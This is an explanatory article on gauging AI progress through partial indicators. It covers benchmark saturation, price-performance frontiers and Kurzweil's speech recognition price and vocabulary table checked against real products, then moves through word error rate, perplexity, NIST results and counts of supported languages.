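# Measuring AI progress with partial indicators such as cost and vocabulary size

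## What a partial indicator is and how a rate is read from it

A partial indicator of AI progress is a number that measures one aspect of an AI system, such as its price or the number of words it can recognise, and is used as a proxy for the system's overall ability. The best-known early example is the inventor Ray Kurzweil's table of prices and vocabulary sizes for speech recognition software. More recent examples include the price of running a language model, the number of languages a translation system handles, and the length of the programming jobs an AI agent can finish. Using such a number to measure general progress assumes that the aspect it measures changes together with those it leaves out. This assumption needs checking, because a model can get cheaper without getting better.

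The more direct approach is to test the system on a benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule. But benchmarks become saturated, meaning that scores get so close to the maximum that they no longer separate one system from another. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) measured saturation in 60 text benchmarks. For each benchmark, they divided the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores by the gap's standard error, roughly the difference that chance alone would produce. They converted this ratio, R, into an index from 0 to 1 using exp(−R²). The index was 0.7 or more on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, which they class as high or very high saturation. Even among benchmarks less than two years old, 43% were saturated, so few benchmarks can be used to track a trend for long.

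The figure of 29 is uncertain, though. An index of 0.7 corresponds to a gap of about 0.6 standard errors, and Akhtar and colleagues used a larger standard error than usual. They replaced the number of questions in the usual formula with its square root so that a few very large benchmarks would not dominate. On a 1,000-question benchmark with top scores around 90%, a gap of 4.5 points therefore counts as high saturation. Under the usual formula, the gap would have to shrink to 0.8 points. When they checked their results with the usual formula, the ranking of benchmarks barely changed, but only 18% of benchmarks stayed in the same saturation band, out of five. The index also rises when the top models' scores are close together but well below the ceiling, which they call stagnation.

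Contamination is a separate problem, in which test questions appear in a model's training data and raise its score without raising its ability. The usual defence is to keep the questions secret. That may help against contamination, but Akhtar and colleagues found secret benchmarks about as saturated as public ones, though they had only four secret ones to examine. Another response is to use a fuller measure, either a broader test or a combination of many benchmarks, such as the capability scales that reduce a model's scores to one number. Partial indicators are checked against these fuller measures.

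### Price, coverage and task length

Partial indicators come in three families. Cost indicators track price or the use of another resource, such as computing. Coverage indicators count the parts of a domain that a system can handle at all, such as words, languages, job tasks, or the streets open to a driverless car. Task-length indicators record how large a task a system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person needs for it.

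Language model vendors charge by the token, a unit of text that is often part of a word. Customers are paying for inference, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines as generating outputs from an input, using what the model learnt in training. Newer models often write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, so the price of a token can fall while the price of an answer rises. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) therefore multiplies tokens used by price per token to get the cost of running a whole benchmark. In its hypothetical example, inference gets ten times cheaper but a 1% gain in performance takes a hundred times as much of it, so the better result costs ten times as much.

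Partial indicators are easy to collect. Gundlach and colleagues recovered token prices for April 2024 to November 2025 from the Internet Archive's copies of one website, Artificial Analysis, which compares models. Price lists and product descriptions also go back decades, to well before today's benchmarks existed.

The other advantage of partial indicators is that they can keep improving for a long time before they reach a ceiling, if they have one. A price that has halved can halve again, and task length can keep doubling as long as people build and time longer tasks. Coverage is limited, for example by the number of languages, but the limit is usually far off. This advantage is smaller when the indicator depends on a benchmark. If the indicator is "the price of scoring 75% on test X", a small, cheap model that saw the questions in training will lower that price, and the drop will look like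 progress.

### The arithmetic of rates

Suppose an indicator has the value x₁ at the start of a period and x₂ at the end, T years later. Then:

- the yearly factor is F = (x₂ / x₁)^(1/T)
- the log rate is r = ln F
- the doubling time, or the halving time if the number is falling, is ln 2 / |r|

The yearly factor is the easiest form of the rate to picture. The log rate is better for calculation because log rates can be added, while yearly factors have to be multiplied. Doubling times are useful for comparing indicators measured in different units.

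For example, Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the price of a given score on GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, fell by a factor of 5.3 a year. So F = 1/5.3 ≈ 0.19, r = ln F ≈ −1.67, and the halving time is 0.693 / 1.67 ≈ 0.41 years, or about five months. Their 90% confidence interval for the factor is 2.4 to 11.5, which corresponds to halving times of about 9.5 to 3.5 months.

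That estimate comes from a regression, which fits a line to the logarithm of price over time, in this case at a constant score. The slope of the line gives r. The two-point formula is cruder because its result depends entirely on which two points one picks. It is least reliable over short periods. If a price halves in two months, the formula gives a 64-fold fall per year, even if the price then stays the same for the other ten months.

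### The price-performance frontier

The cost of running a model means little unless we also know how well the model performs. Here are four invented models, with the cost of running each on one full benchmark and the score it gets.

| Model | Released | Cost of a run | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | January 2025 | $1 | 40% |
| B | January 2025 | $10 | 60% |
| C | January 2026 | $1 | 60% |
| D | January 2026 | $100 | 80% |

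The price-performance frontier is the best score available at each price, or equivalently the lowest price for each score. Gundlach and colleagues call a model dominated, and drop it from the frontier, if another model has a higher score at the same or a lower price, or the same score at a lower price. In January 2025, the frontier consists of models A and B. A year later, it consists of C and D. C dominates both A and B because it scores higher than A at the same price and matches B's score at a tenth of the price.

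The following four readings of the year's progress are all correct. With the score fixed at 60%, the price fell tenfold, from $10 to $1, which is a halving every 3.6 months. With the budget fixed at $1, the score rose by 20 points. With the budget fixed at $10, there was no progress, because the best score that $10 could buy was 60% in both years. The record score at any price rose by 20 points, but the new record cost ten times as much as the old one.

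The steepness of the frontier links the yearly rise in scores at a fixed price to the yearly fall in the price of a fixed score. Suppose that scores rise by c points a year at a fixed price, and by b points for every tenfold increase in spending. Then the price of a fixed score falls by a factor of 10^(c/b) a year. If c = 10 and b = 20, the price falls about threefold a year. If c is still 10 but b is 5, it falls a hundredfold. The same yearly gain in scores therefore implies a much larger fall in price when extra spending buys fewer points.

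Real data show the same split. For frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues estimated how fast the odds of a right answer (right answers divided by wrong ones) were growing. The odds grew about 3.7-fold a year when cost was ignored and about twofold when the cost of the run was held constant, which is roughly half the rate on a log scale. On a benchmark of competition mathematics, the same adjustment lowered the rate by only about 15%, so the size of the gap depends a good deal on the test. Meanwhile, the cost of running the record-holding model rose between 3- and 18-fold a year.

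Fixed-score figures can also get very large if the starting point is expensive. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025), which tests models on what teachers know about teaching, reports that the small open model Qwen 3 8B almost matched the top score of April 2024 for 3.5 cents, a cost reduction of more than 400 times. The benchmark came out in June 2025, so T is at most 14 months and the yearly factor is at least 170, compared with 5.3 for GPQA-Diamond. But the top score is by definition the most expensive point on the frontier, and falling slightly short of it may make a large difference to the cost, because the last few points are often the most expensive. The benchmark also had a spread of about 20 points between the best and worst models at any one price, so an average over all models on sale would track something quite different from the frontier.

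### Costs other than price

Money is the easiest cost to count because vendors publish their prices. In *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2018) list other resources that AI systems use, including data, expert knowledge, human oversight, software, computing, hardware, network capacity and development time. Researchers mostly plotted performance by year and left these resources out. Such a chart shows progress when a program scores slightly higher by using a hundred times the computing, but none when a program matches last year's score with a tenth of the data. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues worried that these charts would steer researchers towards record scores and away from efficiency and generality.

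They also cared about when a cost arises and who bears it. Early speech recognition systems needed training once and then hours of customisation for each user, while later ones worked without the customisation. With enough users, the cost of building the system is almost nothing per user, and nearly all the remaining cost is the hours of customisation, which the purchase price does not include. Their example of a cost borne by someone else is automated call centres, which saved companies money on wages but wasted callers' time and frustrated them.

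People value these benefits and costs differently, so one can't rank systems by subtracting the costs from the benefits. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues instead propose testing whether an advance expands the Pareto surface, which is the frontier of the last section with more than two dimensions. An advance counts if it offers a combination of performance and costs that no existing system matched or bettered, and that some known group of users would want. They also give credit to two kinds of near miss: a method slightly inside the surface that lets users trade performance against cost more easily, and a method very unlike the dominant one, which might matter if the dominant one stalls. Both allowances seem sensible, but they make the test less mechanical because they require judgement.

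The first of their two case studies was Alpha*, their label for the series of board-game programs from the AI company DeepMind. They compared the programs on playing strength, computing and human input, which they measured by the rating of the players a program had learnt from. AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Zero formed the frontier. The original AlphaGo Fan was not on it because AlphaGo Zero played better, used less computing and needed no human games. AlphaZero was not on it either, although people saw it as a breakthrough. They explained this by its generality, since it played chess and shogi as well as Go, the only game the AlphaGo programs played. That is surely right, but generality was not one of the three axes, so their test did not measure the most important thing about AlphaZero.

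The computing axis is also incomplete. In the 2022 revision of *Between Progress and Potential Impact of AI*, where the frontier is now AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, the computing figures exclude the games that the programs played against themselves to generate training data. According to the revision, those games took most of the computing used for AlphaGo Master, AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero. The finding that AlphaGo Zero needed less computing than AlphaGo Fan therefore depends on excluding most of the computing that AlphaGo Zero used.

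Something similar happened in the second case study, on the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of Atari games that researchers use to test learning programs. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues put three kinds of system on the frontier of score against computing: versions of one called REACTOR, an early one called Best Linear, and ES FF, which learns by trying out random changes to its own parameters. The revision gives ES FF a median score of 40 for 0.04 CPU-days, or one processor running for an hour. But Salimans, Ho and colleagues (2017), who built ES FF, report in *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* that they trained it in an hour per game by using 720 processors at once, which is 30 CPU-days. REACTOR's shorter run used ten processors for two days, or about 20 CPU-days, and scored 186. ES FF therefore used more computing than REACTOR and scored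 much lower, so it drops off the frontier. The chart had used elapsed time as the measure of computing, although Martínez-Plumed and colleagues list the two separately.

The broader pattern that Martínez-Plumed and colleagues report probably still holds after these corrections. Go researchers mainly pursued playing strength, while Atari researchers paid little attention to computing at first and more later. Missing information caused much of the difficulty. The Atari papers regularly reported only data, computing and performance, and where computing figures were missing, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues estimated them from the type of method or from later papers. They could not draw a frontier at all for the voice assistants added in the revision, such as Siri and Alexa, because the companies' documentation gave none of the costs.

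## Price and vocabulary size in speech recognition

Unlike the makers of Siri and Alexa, the companies that sold dictation software in the 1980s and 1990s had to advertise a price, and they usually advertised the size of the vocabulary too. Ray Kurzweil founded one of these companies. To show that software was improving exponentially, Kurzweil (2001), in *the Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave these figures for speech recognition:

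| | 1985 | 1995 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Vocabulary (words) | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Continuous speech? | No | No | Yes |
| User training (minutes) | 180 | 60 | 5 |
| Accuracy | Poor | Fair | Good |

The table is part of an argument about the economy. Kurzweil believed that official statistics missed much of the improvement in products, and that software prices were falling even faster than hardware prices. (His better-known forecasts, about when computers will match the brain, rest on computing per dollar instead.)

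The price falls 100-fold in 15 years, which is 1.36-fold a year, or a halving about every 27 months. Vocabulary grows 100-fold over the same period, also 1.36-fold a year. Dividing vocabulary by price gives words per dollar, which rises 10,000-fold, from 0.2 to 2,000, or 1.85-fold a year. The combined rate is so high partly because the division counts a tenfold larger vocabulary as worth exactly as much as a tenfold lower price, though buyers had no particular reason to value them equally.

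Progress also seems to speed up. The number of words per dollar doubles every 18 months between 1985 and 1995, and every nine months between 1995 and 2000. This fits Kurzweil's theory that the rate of exponential growth itself keeps growing. But with only three dates, the speed-up depends entirely on the 1995 figures, and all the prices and vocabulary sizes are round numbers. At a steady rate, the 1995 figures would have been about $230 and 21,500 words. IBM was selling a 22,000-word program for under $100 by about 1996, so the steady-rate figures are at least as close to the products on sale at the time.

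The table includes the user's own time, as Martínez-Plumed and colleagues would have wanted. Its weak point is the last row, accuracy, which is the most direct measure of how well the software worked but the only quantity that Kurzweil described with adjectives instead of numbers.

### Checking the table against real products

The table's 1985 vocabulary matches the record. Kurzweil's company introduced a 1,000-word recogniser that year, according to *Developing Continuous Speech Recognition Technology that Uses Natural Language Processing Commands*, a report by the US government's Advanced Technology Program on a project that it part-funded at the company. But in 1987 the company introduced a 20,000-word recogniser, with twice the vocabulary that the table gives for 1995. Its rival Dragon Systems followed with DragonDictate 30K in 1990. In 1997, Dragon demonstrated a program with 230,000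 words, according to Garfinkel's *Enter the Dragon* (1998).

With these products included in the series, vocabulary growth slows down instead of speeding up. Vocabulary size grew about 4.5-fold a year from 1985 to 1987, but only 1.13-fold a year from 20,000 words in 1987 to the table's 100,000 in 2000. Even if the series ends with Dragon's 230,000 words in 1997, the growth rate after 1987 is 1.28-fold a year.

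It isn't always clear which words the makers were counting. The trade journal Pen-Based Computing's *Speech Recognition on Handhelds Getting Nearer (but not yet)* (1994) described Kurzweil Voice for Windows as incorporating knowledge of about 200,000 words, 20 times the table's figure for 1995. The larger number may include a reserve dictionary as well as the words the program was actively matching against speech.

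The table's prices are further off. It lists $5,000 for 1985, but in *Can we talk?*, Henry (1986) expected Kurzweil's next machine, the 10,000-word VoiceWriter, to sell for about $24,000. *Speech's Price War*, an article by the consultants Peter Fleming and Robert Andersen in the trade magazine Speech Technology from about 1996, gives later prices. In 1991, Kurzweil's company charged $20,000 to $30,000 for a medical dictation system, including the computer and installation. Dragon charged about $10,000 for a system without a computer. Kurzweil Voice cost $995 in May 1994, and by about 1996 Kurzweil, Dragon and IBM all had starter editions for under $100.

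In 1991, prices were well above Kurzweil's figures, but they fell roughly 100-fold over the next five years. The price of the best product rose again in June 1997, when Dragon launched NaturallySpeaking for $700. It recognised continuous speech, whereas all the cheap programs still required a pause after each word. By the autumn of 1998, its cheapest edition cost $99.95.

The yearly rate depends a good deal on which two products one compares:

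| Earlier price | Later price | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil's table, 1985: $5,000 | Kurzweil's table, 2000: $50 | 1.4-fold |
| Planned VoiceWriter, 1986: $24,000 | Kurzweil Voice with sound board, 1994: $995 | 1.5-fold |
| Kurzweil medical system with computer, 1991: about $25,000 | NaturallySpeaking plus a new PC, 1998: about $2,100 | 1.4-fold |
| Dragon system without computer, 1991: about $10,000 | NaturallySpeaking without PC, 1998: $99.95 | 1.9-fold |
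| NaturallySpeaking at launch, June 1997: $700 | Cheapest NaturallySpeaking, autumn 1998: $99.95 | 4.7-fold |
| NaturallySpeaking at launch, June 1997: $700 | NaturallySpeaking Deluxe, autumn 1998: $695 | None |

The last two comparisons start from the same product and end in the same season. By 1998, Dragon had split its original program into four products, from Point & Speak at $59 to the Deluxe edition at $695. The price fell sharply if measured by the cheapest product with the same name, but did not change if measured by the one with the most features.

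Hardware explains much of the gap between the two comparisons that begin in 1991. Early systems came with a computer or a special processing card. Kurzweil Voice still included a sound board and microphone, but the buyer had to own a fairly powerful PC. By about 1996, an ordinary sound card was enough, so the advertised price no longer included the hardware, which buyers paid for when they bought the PC. Garfinkel found that NaturallySpeaking needed a faster machine and two to four times as much memory as Dragon claimed.

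The disappearance of special hardware reflected real technical progress. Makhoul and Schwartz (1994) explained in *State of the Art in Continuous Speech Recognition* that researchers had until recently expected accurate real-time recognition of large vocabularies to need special chips or several processors. Better search algorithms then made recognition at least 100 times faster, and workstations became about 100 times faster over a decade. The price of speech recognition software reflects this progress only indirectly, when the product no longer has to include a special card.

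Competition also affected prices. Copying software costs almost nothing, so a company can cut its price sharply without any change in the technology. When Dragon launched NaturallySpeaking, IBM cut the price of VoiceType, its older program that required pauses between words, to $49.95, a fourteenth of Dragon's price. Two months later, IBM released its own continuous-speech program, ViaVoice, at $99, and Dragon had to cut its price to $299 and then $199. An industry analyst who had used both programs thought they were about equally accurate. Most of Dragon's price cut therefore seems to have come from IBM's entry into the market, although IBM could enter only because it had the technology too.

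Buyers also seem to have valued continuous speech much more than vocabulary. Around 1996, IBM and Philips were selling continuous dictation software with narrow specialist vocabularies for about $5,000, while a general 22,000-word program that required pauses between words cost under $100. Measured in words per dollar, the specialist software looks like a step backwards of more than a decade.

Training time is similarly uncertain. In 1998, Garfinkel told buyers to expect to spend about an hour adjusting volume levels and teaching the program their voice, which is the table's figure for 1995. But in about 1996, Kurzweil's company was advertising a program that needed no training and got 90% of words right, though speakers had to pause.

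The table omits speed. The following three systems are equal if compared only by vocabulary size. Harpy, a program from Carnegie Mellon University, recognised 1,000 words of continuous speech in 1976, according to *Audrey, Alexa, Hal, and More* (Spicer, 2021), a museum history of the field. The Bakers then wrote another 1,000-word continuous speech program at IBM, which took about an hour to decode one sentence. Henry reported that an early 1,000-word machine from Kurzweil's company took two and a half minutes to print one word.

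### What vocabulary size measures

A recogniser's vocabulary is the list of words it can output. If the speaker uses a word that is not on the list, called an out-of-vocabulary word, the recogniser will get it wrong, usually by outputting a similar-sounding word from the list. A larger vocabulary removes some of these errors. It doesn't directly improve recognition of the words already on the list, and it can make them slightly harder to recognise by adding more words to confuse them with.

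Each added word also helps less than the one before. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, under which a word's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, so the 10,000th most common word appears about a tenth as often as the 1,000th. Going from 10,000 to 100,000 words therefore helps about as much as going from 1,000 to 10,000, but takes ten times as many new words. In 1990, a research system with an 86,000-word vocabulary lacked less than 2% of the words in ordinary newspapers, magazines and novels, so doubling its vocabulary could have helped with at most about 2% of the words in such texts. Most of the missing words were proper names.

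Fleming and Andersen thought that 5,000 or 10,000 words would be enough for many people, who could add words as they needed them. They estimated that choosing 10,000 words over 60,000 might save a buyer $100 or more in memory and disk space, so for these customers a 100,000-word vocabulary was mostly an added expense.

Vocabulary was also easy to increase. Recognisers in the 1990s built each word out of phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. To add a word, a developer only had to supply its pronunciation and fit it into the program's statistics on word order. Makhoul and Schwartz noted that the error rate for words added this way was about twice that for words the system had trained on, but the added words still counted towards the total. The computing power needed also grew much more slowly than the vocabulary. A 2,000-word air travel task ran in real time on one workstation, and a 20,000-word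 dictation task ran in real time on another with about three times the power.

By the late 1990s, vocabulary size was no longer much use as a measure of progress. Huang, Baker and Reddy, three veterans of the field, write in *A Historical Perspective of Speech Recognition* (2014) that the vocabulary of dictation programs had become effectively unlimited. Users could no longer tell which rare words were in the dictionary, and the programs learnt new ones, such as the names of colleagues, from corrections. Coverage had little room left to improve, but users still had plenty of errors to correct.

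### Word error rate

The standard measure of those errors is the word error rate. A scorer lines up the transcript with what the speaker really said and counts the wrong words (substitutions, S), the missing words (deletions, D) and the added words (insertions, I). If the speaker said N words, then

word error rate = (S + D + I) / N

If someone says "send the final report to Anna today" and the program writes "send a final report Anna today please", it has replaced "the" with "a", dropped "to" and added "please". Three errors in seven words give an error rate of 43%. The rate can exceed 100% if the program adds enough words, so it isn't exactly 100% minus accuracy, although people often treat 80% accuracy and a 20% error rate as the same thing.

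Scoring conventions matter for short texts. In *Dramatic reading of ASR voicemail transcription*, a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, a phone transcribed "John Scalzi's voicemail messages" as "John Scalzi is voicemail messages". The post treats the 's as a separate word, so there is one substitution in 11 words, an error rate of 9%. If "Scalzi's" is counted as one word, there is one substitution and one insertion in 10 words, or 20%.

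A more serious limitation is that the measure weights every word equally. Shmyrev (2010), in *No More Word Error Rate*, repeats an example of a voicemail in which the caller explained that a lunchtime appointment had run late and that they were hurrying back. The software got 17 of the 26 words right, but it turned the appointment into "a list of women" and lost almost all of the message. In the example above, changing "the" to "a" would count as much as changing "Anna" to "Hannah", although only the wrong name would send the report to the wrong person.

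Word error rate is a much fuller measure than vocabulary size. It includes out-of-vocabulary words, each of which causes at least one error, as well as mistakes on words in the vocabulary.

### Perplexity and speaking style

Speech recognisers in the 1990s chose between possible transcripts by combining two scores. An acoustic model estimated how well each transcript fitted the sound, and a language model estimated how likely people were to say those words in that order. Garfinkel gives the example of "I love you". "I love Hugh" fits the sound just as well but is a less common phrase, while "I loathe you" is good English but fits the sound less well.

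How much the language model helps depends on how predictable the speech is, which perplexity measures. If the model gives a test text of M words the probability P, the perplexity is P^(−1/M). For example, if it gives the four words of a sentence probabilities of 1/10, 1/100, 1/20 and 1/50, then P is one in a million and the perplexity is 1,000,000^(1/4), or about 32. This means that each word is, on average, as uncertain as a choice among 32 equally likely words. Perplexity equals the vocabulary size only when every word is always equally likely.

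In 2013, Language Log's *High-entropy speech recognition, automatic and otherwise* reported an experiment by Chin-Hui Lee and I-Fan Chen that separates the two quantities. They tested one recogniser on Wall Street Journal sentences that used only the 5,000 most common words, and changed only the language model.

| What the language model knew | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| The two preceding words | 58 | 5.1% |
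| The preceding word | 110 | 7.4% |
| How common each word is | 742 | 32.8% |
| Nothing | 4,987 | 69.2% |

The vocabulary was 5,000 words throughout, yet the error rate rose almost 14-fold. This is strong evidence that vocabulary size alone is a poor guide to accuracy. Makhoul and Schwartz had similarly said in 1994 that how freely speakers combine words matters more than how many words there are. Their rule of thumb was that error grows with the square root of perplexity. From a starting error rate of 5.1%, the rule predicts 7.0% at a perplexity of 110, close to the true figure. But it predicts only 18% at 742 and 47% at 4,987, so it doesn't work for large changes in perplexity.

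People depend less on this kind of help. The same Language Log post describes a 1978 experiment by George Doddington and Barbara Hydrick, in which listeners had an error rate of 2.3% on isolated words from a list of over 26,000. This isn't directly comparable with the 69.2% that Lee and Chen's recogniser got without a language model, because isolated words are easier to recognise than connected ones. But the difference suggests that the recogniser was relying on predictable text to make up for poor recognition of speech sounds.

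Speaking style also affects difficulty. People reading aloud speak fairly clearly and in complete sentences, but in conversation they hesitate, restart and slur their words. A test of conversational speech can therefore be very hard even with a modest vocabulary and low perplexity.

### Vocabulary against error in the NIST tests

The best comparison of vocabulary with accuracy comes from a series of tests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, ran for research funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The early tests used Resource Management, a collection of sentences about naval resources, read aloud and drawn from a 1,000-word vocabulary. The teams took a new test every six to nine months and shared their methods after each one. Makhoul and Schwartz report that error fell fivefold in five years, or about 1.38-fold a year, and they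 credit this cycle of testing and sharing. The vocabulary stayed at 1,000 words throughout, so measured by vocabulary size there was no progress.

Researchers then moved to harder material. Pallett (1992), in *DARPA February 1992 Pilot Corpus CSR "Dry Run" Benchmark Test Results*, described the switch to sentences from the Wall Street Journal, which allowed tests with 5,000 and 20,000 words. Broadcast news came next, and conversation became a separate test. *Performance vs. Perplexity*, a summary from around 2000, gives typical results for this family of tests and two simpler ones:

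| Task | Vocabulary | Perplexity | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken digits | 11 | 11 | About 0% |
| Spoken letters and digits | 36 | 36 | 8% |
| Resource Management | 1,000 | 60 | 4% |
| Air travel queries | 1,800 | 12 | 4% |
| Wall Street Journal, mostly read aloud | 20,000 | 200–250 | 15% |
| Broadcast news | Over 80,000 | 200–250 | 20% |
| Conversation | Over 50,000 | 100–150 | 30% |

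Letters and digits had twice the error rate of Resource Management, presumably because "B", "D" and "E" sound alike, even though their vocabulary was less than a twenty-fifth of the size. Conversation had a lower perplexity than broadcast news, and apparently a smaller vocabulary, but 50% more errors. For the 5,000-word task, the closest figure is Lee and Chen's 5.1%, from a recogniser built more than a decade later.

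Across all seven tasks, error tends to rise with vocabulary about as regularly as it rises with perplexity, because researchers made several things harder at once. Between Resource Management and conversation, vocabulary grew at least 50-fold, perplexity doubled, and speakers talked freely instead of reading aloud. It is impossible to tell from the seven averages how much each change contributed, so Lee and Chen's experiment is more informative.

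Perplexity alone does not reliably predict error rates either. In May 2000, William Fisher of NIST proposed a formula in which the error rate in per cent is about 6.48 × log₂(perplexity) − 12.37. For conversation, it gives about 33%, close to the 30% in the table. For read speech, it overestimates the error by a factor of 2.5 or more, giving 26% for Resource Management, where the true figure was 4%, and 38% for the Wall Street Journal, where it was 15%. This difference is further evidence that speaking style has a large effect of its own.

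Within one test, the vocabulary stays fixed while the error rate falls. *1998 Broadcast News Benchmark Test Results* (Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues, 1998) reports that the lowest error rate on broadcast news fell from 16.2% to 13.5% in a single year. When researchers decided that a test had become too easy, they moved to a harder one, and vocabulary size and the error rate usually both jumped. A chart of vocabulary size therefore largely shows when researchers changed tests.

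The systems that set record error rates were also more accurate than anything a customer could buy. The system with a 13.5% error rate had no limit on computing time. Systems that had to finish within ten times the length of the recording had an error rate of 16.1%, and a dictation program had to keep up with the speaker on a home PC. Huang, Baker and Reddy attribute Dragon's success to simpler algorithms with a better balance of cost and performance rather than to lower error rates. The only advantage of Kurzweil's table over the NIST results is that it describes things people could afford.

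### The claim that accuracy had stopped improving

The writer Robert Fortner, in *Rest in Peas* (2010), puts people's vocabularies at between 10,000 and 150,000 words, so the commercial 20,000-word recogniser of 1987 already fell within the human range. That range is too wide to show exactly when software passed the average person, but Dragon's 30,000 words in 1990 and the 200,000 claimed for Kurzweil Voice in 1994 suggest the early 1990s. Fortner contrasts these vocabularies with the error rate, which was 90% in 1993 and fell below 50% in 1995.

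That contrast is a little unfair to the products, because the 90% figure appears to come from NIST's tests on conversation, while the products took dictation from one cooperative user who paused between words. But the contrast is still a fair objection to using vocabulary size to measure how well computers could recognise speech in general, since a computer could have a human-sized vocabulary and still get nearly everything in an ordinary conversation wrong.

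Fortner's main claim was that accuracy had stopped improving in 2001, at about 80%, compared with up to 98% for humans. He wrote that more data and computing no longer helped and that DARPA had moved its money elsewhere. He blamed the statistical method itself. Sound and word statistics, he argued, did not contain enough information for a machine to recognise speech without understanding it. People had expected speech recognition to lead to artificial intelligence, but it now seemed that artificial intelligence would have to come first. The economist Arnold Kling, writing on EconLog in 2010, took this as support for his view that computing power alone would not solve such problems and that Kurzweil was too optimistic.

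A commenter there, Mark Bahner, objected that Fortner had picked one curve from NIST's chart, the one for a set of telephone conversations called Switchboard. That curve ended in 2002, while another for conversational speech continued to 2004 and still showed improvement. NIST's *Rich Transcription Evaluation* confirms that the agency tested conversational telephone speech in 2003 and 2004 and continued testing speech from meetings until 2009. Fortner was wrong that the conversational tests ended in 2002, and the Switchboard curve can't show whether accuracy improved after that year.

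Roberto Pieraccini, the chief technology officer of a speech technology company, replied in Speech Technology's *Why We Don't Have HAL 9000...Yet* that an accuracy figure means nothing without a well-defined task. Telephone systems that only had to recognise a few kinds of answer were reaching accuracy in the high 90s, in percent. He agreed that DARPA had ended some projects in 2001, but said the money had gone to interpreting foreign speech and text for security purposes after the 11 September attacks. He also guessed that some bright student would eventually find a better method.

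That guess was roughly right. Researchers at the University of Toronto and Microsoft developed recognisers based on deep neural networks, which learn features from the sound instead of relying on ones that engineers designed. Huang, Baker and Reddy describe how these networks replaced the older statistical model of speech sounds, and how other neural networks improved the language model. At first, the new systems kept much of the older design, including the hidden Markov models that the Bakers had introduced in the 1970s. The statistical approach that Fortner had called a dead end turned out to need a better model and more data.

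In 2016, Microsoft announced that its system had matched professional transcribers on a set of Switchboard conversations that NIST had used in 2000. Language Log's *Human parity in conversational speech recognition* (2016) gives the professionals' error rate as 5.9%, about three times the 2% implied by Fortner's figure of 98% accuracy. According to *wer are we*, a list of published results, speech recognition systems had reached an error rate of 4.9% on that test by April 2020. That is about a quarter of the 20% at which Fortner thought the field had stuck. He may well have been right that progress was slow in the 2000s, but his explanation was wrong.

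Switchboard scores make speech recognition look better than it is, however. The callers were strangers discussing a topic the organisers gave them. Most of the speakers in the test also appear in the training recordings, which is a mild form of contamination because a system may have adapted to their voices. On CallHome, a companion set of telephone calls, the April 2020 system had an error rate of 9.5%, almost twice its rate on Switchboard.

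Price and vocabulary size were of little use for tracking any of this. Phone makers were giving speech recognition away by the early 2010s, so progress could no longer be measured by how fast the price halved. (In 1976, Reddy had predicted a $20,000 system within ten years.) Vocabulary size had also lost its meaning. The April 2020 system builds words from fragments, so it can write words that are on no list. The words per dollar in Kurzweil's table had become impossible to calculate during some of the largest gains in accuracy on conversation.

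Recognizing clean, read-aloud speech is now close to solved. Codesota's *Speech Recognition Benchmarks* (2026), a website's history of these tests, gives modern systems an error rate of 1.5% to 2% on LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook recordings. Some of the remaining errors are probably mistakes in the reference transcripts. Wizwand's *speech recognition* lists a best result of 1.42% on one of the Wall Street Journal tests from November 1992. So researchers have moved on again, to noisy rooms, several speakers at once and more languages.

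Errors are still two to three times as common on noisy, accented and multilingual speech, according to Codesota's *Speech Recognition*. Recognisers also struggle with medical, legal and technical terms, and with people who switch languages mid-sentence. Accents have long been a problem. Makhoul and Schwartz described a small trial on Resource Management in which four speakers, whose native languages were Arabic, Hebrew, Chinese and British English, had eight times the error rate of Americans. Using two minutes of speech from each speaker cut their errors fivefold, with no words added to the vocabulary.

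## Counting what a system covers: languages, job tasks and driving areas

Vocabulary size is only one of many coverage indicators. To build any of them, someone has to choose a list of items, a rule for when an item counts as covered, and a weight for each item. If item i has weight wᵢ, and cᵢ is 1 when the item counts as covered and 0 when it doesn't, then

coverage = Σ wᵢcᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Some indicators also give partial credit, with cᵢ between 0 and 1. A plain count such as "1,600 languages" weights every item as 1 and omits the division.

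All three choices can change the figure a great deal. Suppose a speech recogniser accepts five languages:

| Language | Speakers (millions) | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 4% |
| B | 10 | 8% |
| C | 8 | 15% |
| D | 7 | 18% |
| E | 5 | 40% |

Coverage figures for the same recogniser vary with the error limit, the weighting and the list of languages. If a language counts as covered when its error rate is at most 10%, and all five languages have equal weight, coverage is 40%, because only A and B qualify. Raising the limit to 20% adds C and D and doubles coverage to 80%. Keeping the 10% limit but weighting by speakers also gives 80%, because A and B have 80 million of the 100 million speakers. With no limit, coverage is 100%. Adding five languages that the recogniser can't handle would halve any of the equally weighted figures.

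Coverage is a good sign of ability when someone tests each item against a fixed limit, or when a company would face serious consequences for including an item its system can't handle. Otherwise, it mainly reflects what the company chose to support.

### Languages

Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, recognises speech in 99 languages. *Omnilingual ASR* (Keren, Kozhevnikov et al., 2025) compares it with Google's Universal Speech Model (100 languages) and Meta's MMS (about 1,100). The paper's own system, also from Meta, supports more than 1,600, including over 500 that no earlier system had supported. From Whisper to this system, coverage grew 16-fold in about three years, or 2.5-fold a year, though most of the growth came in the single step from 100 to 1,100.

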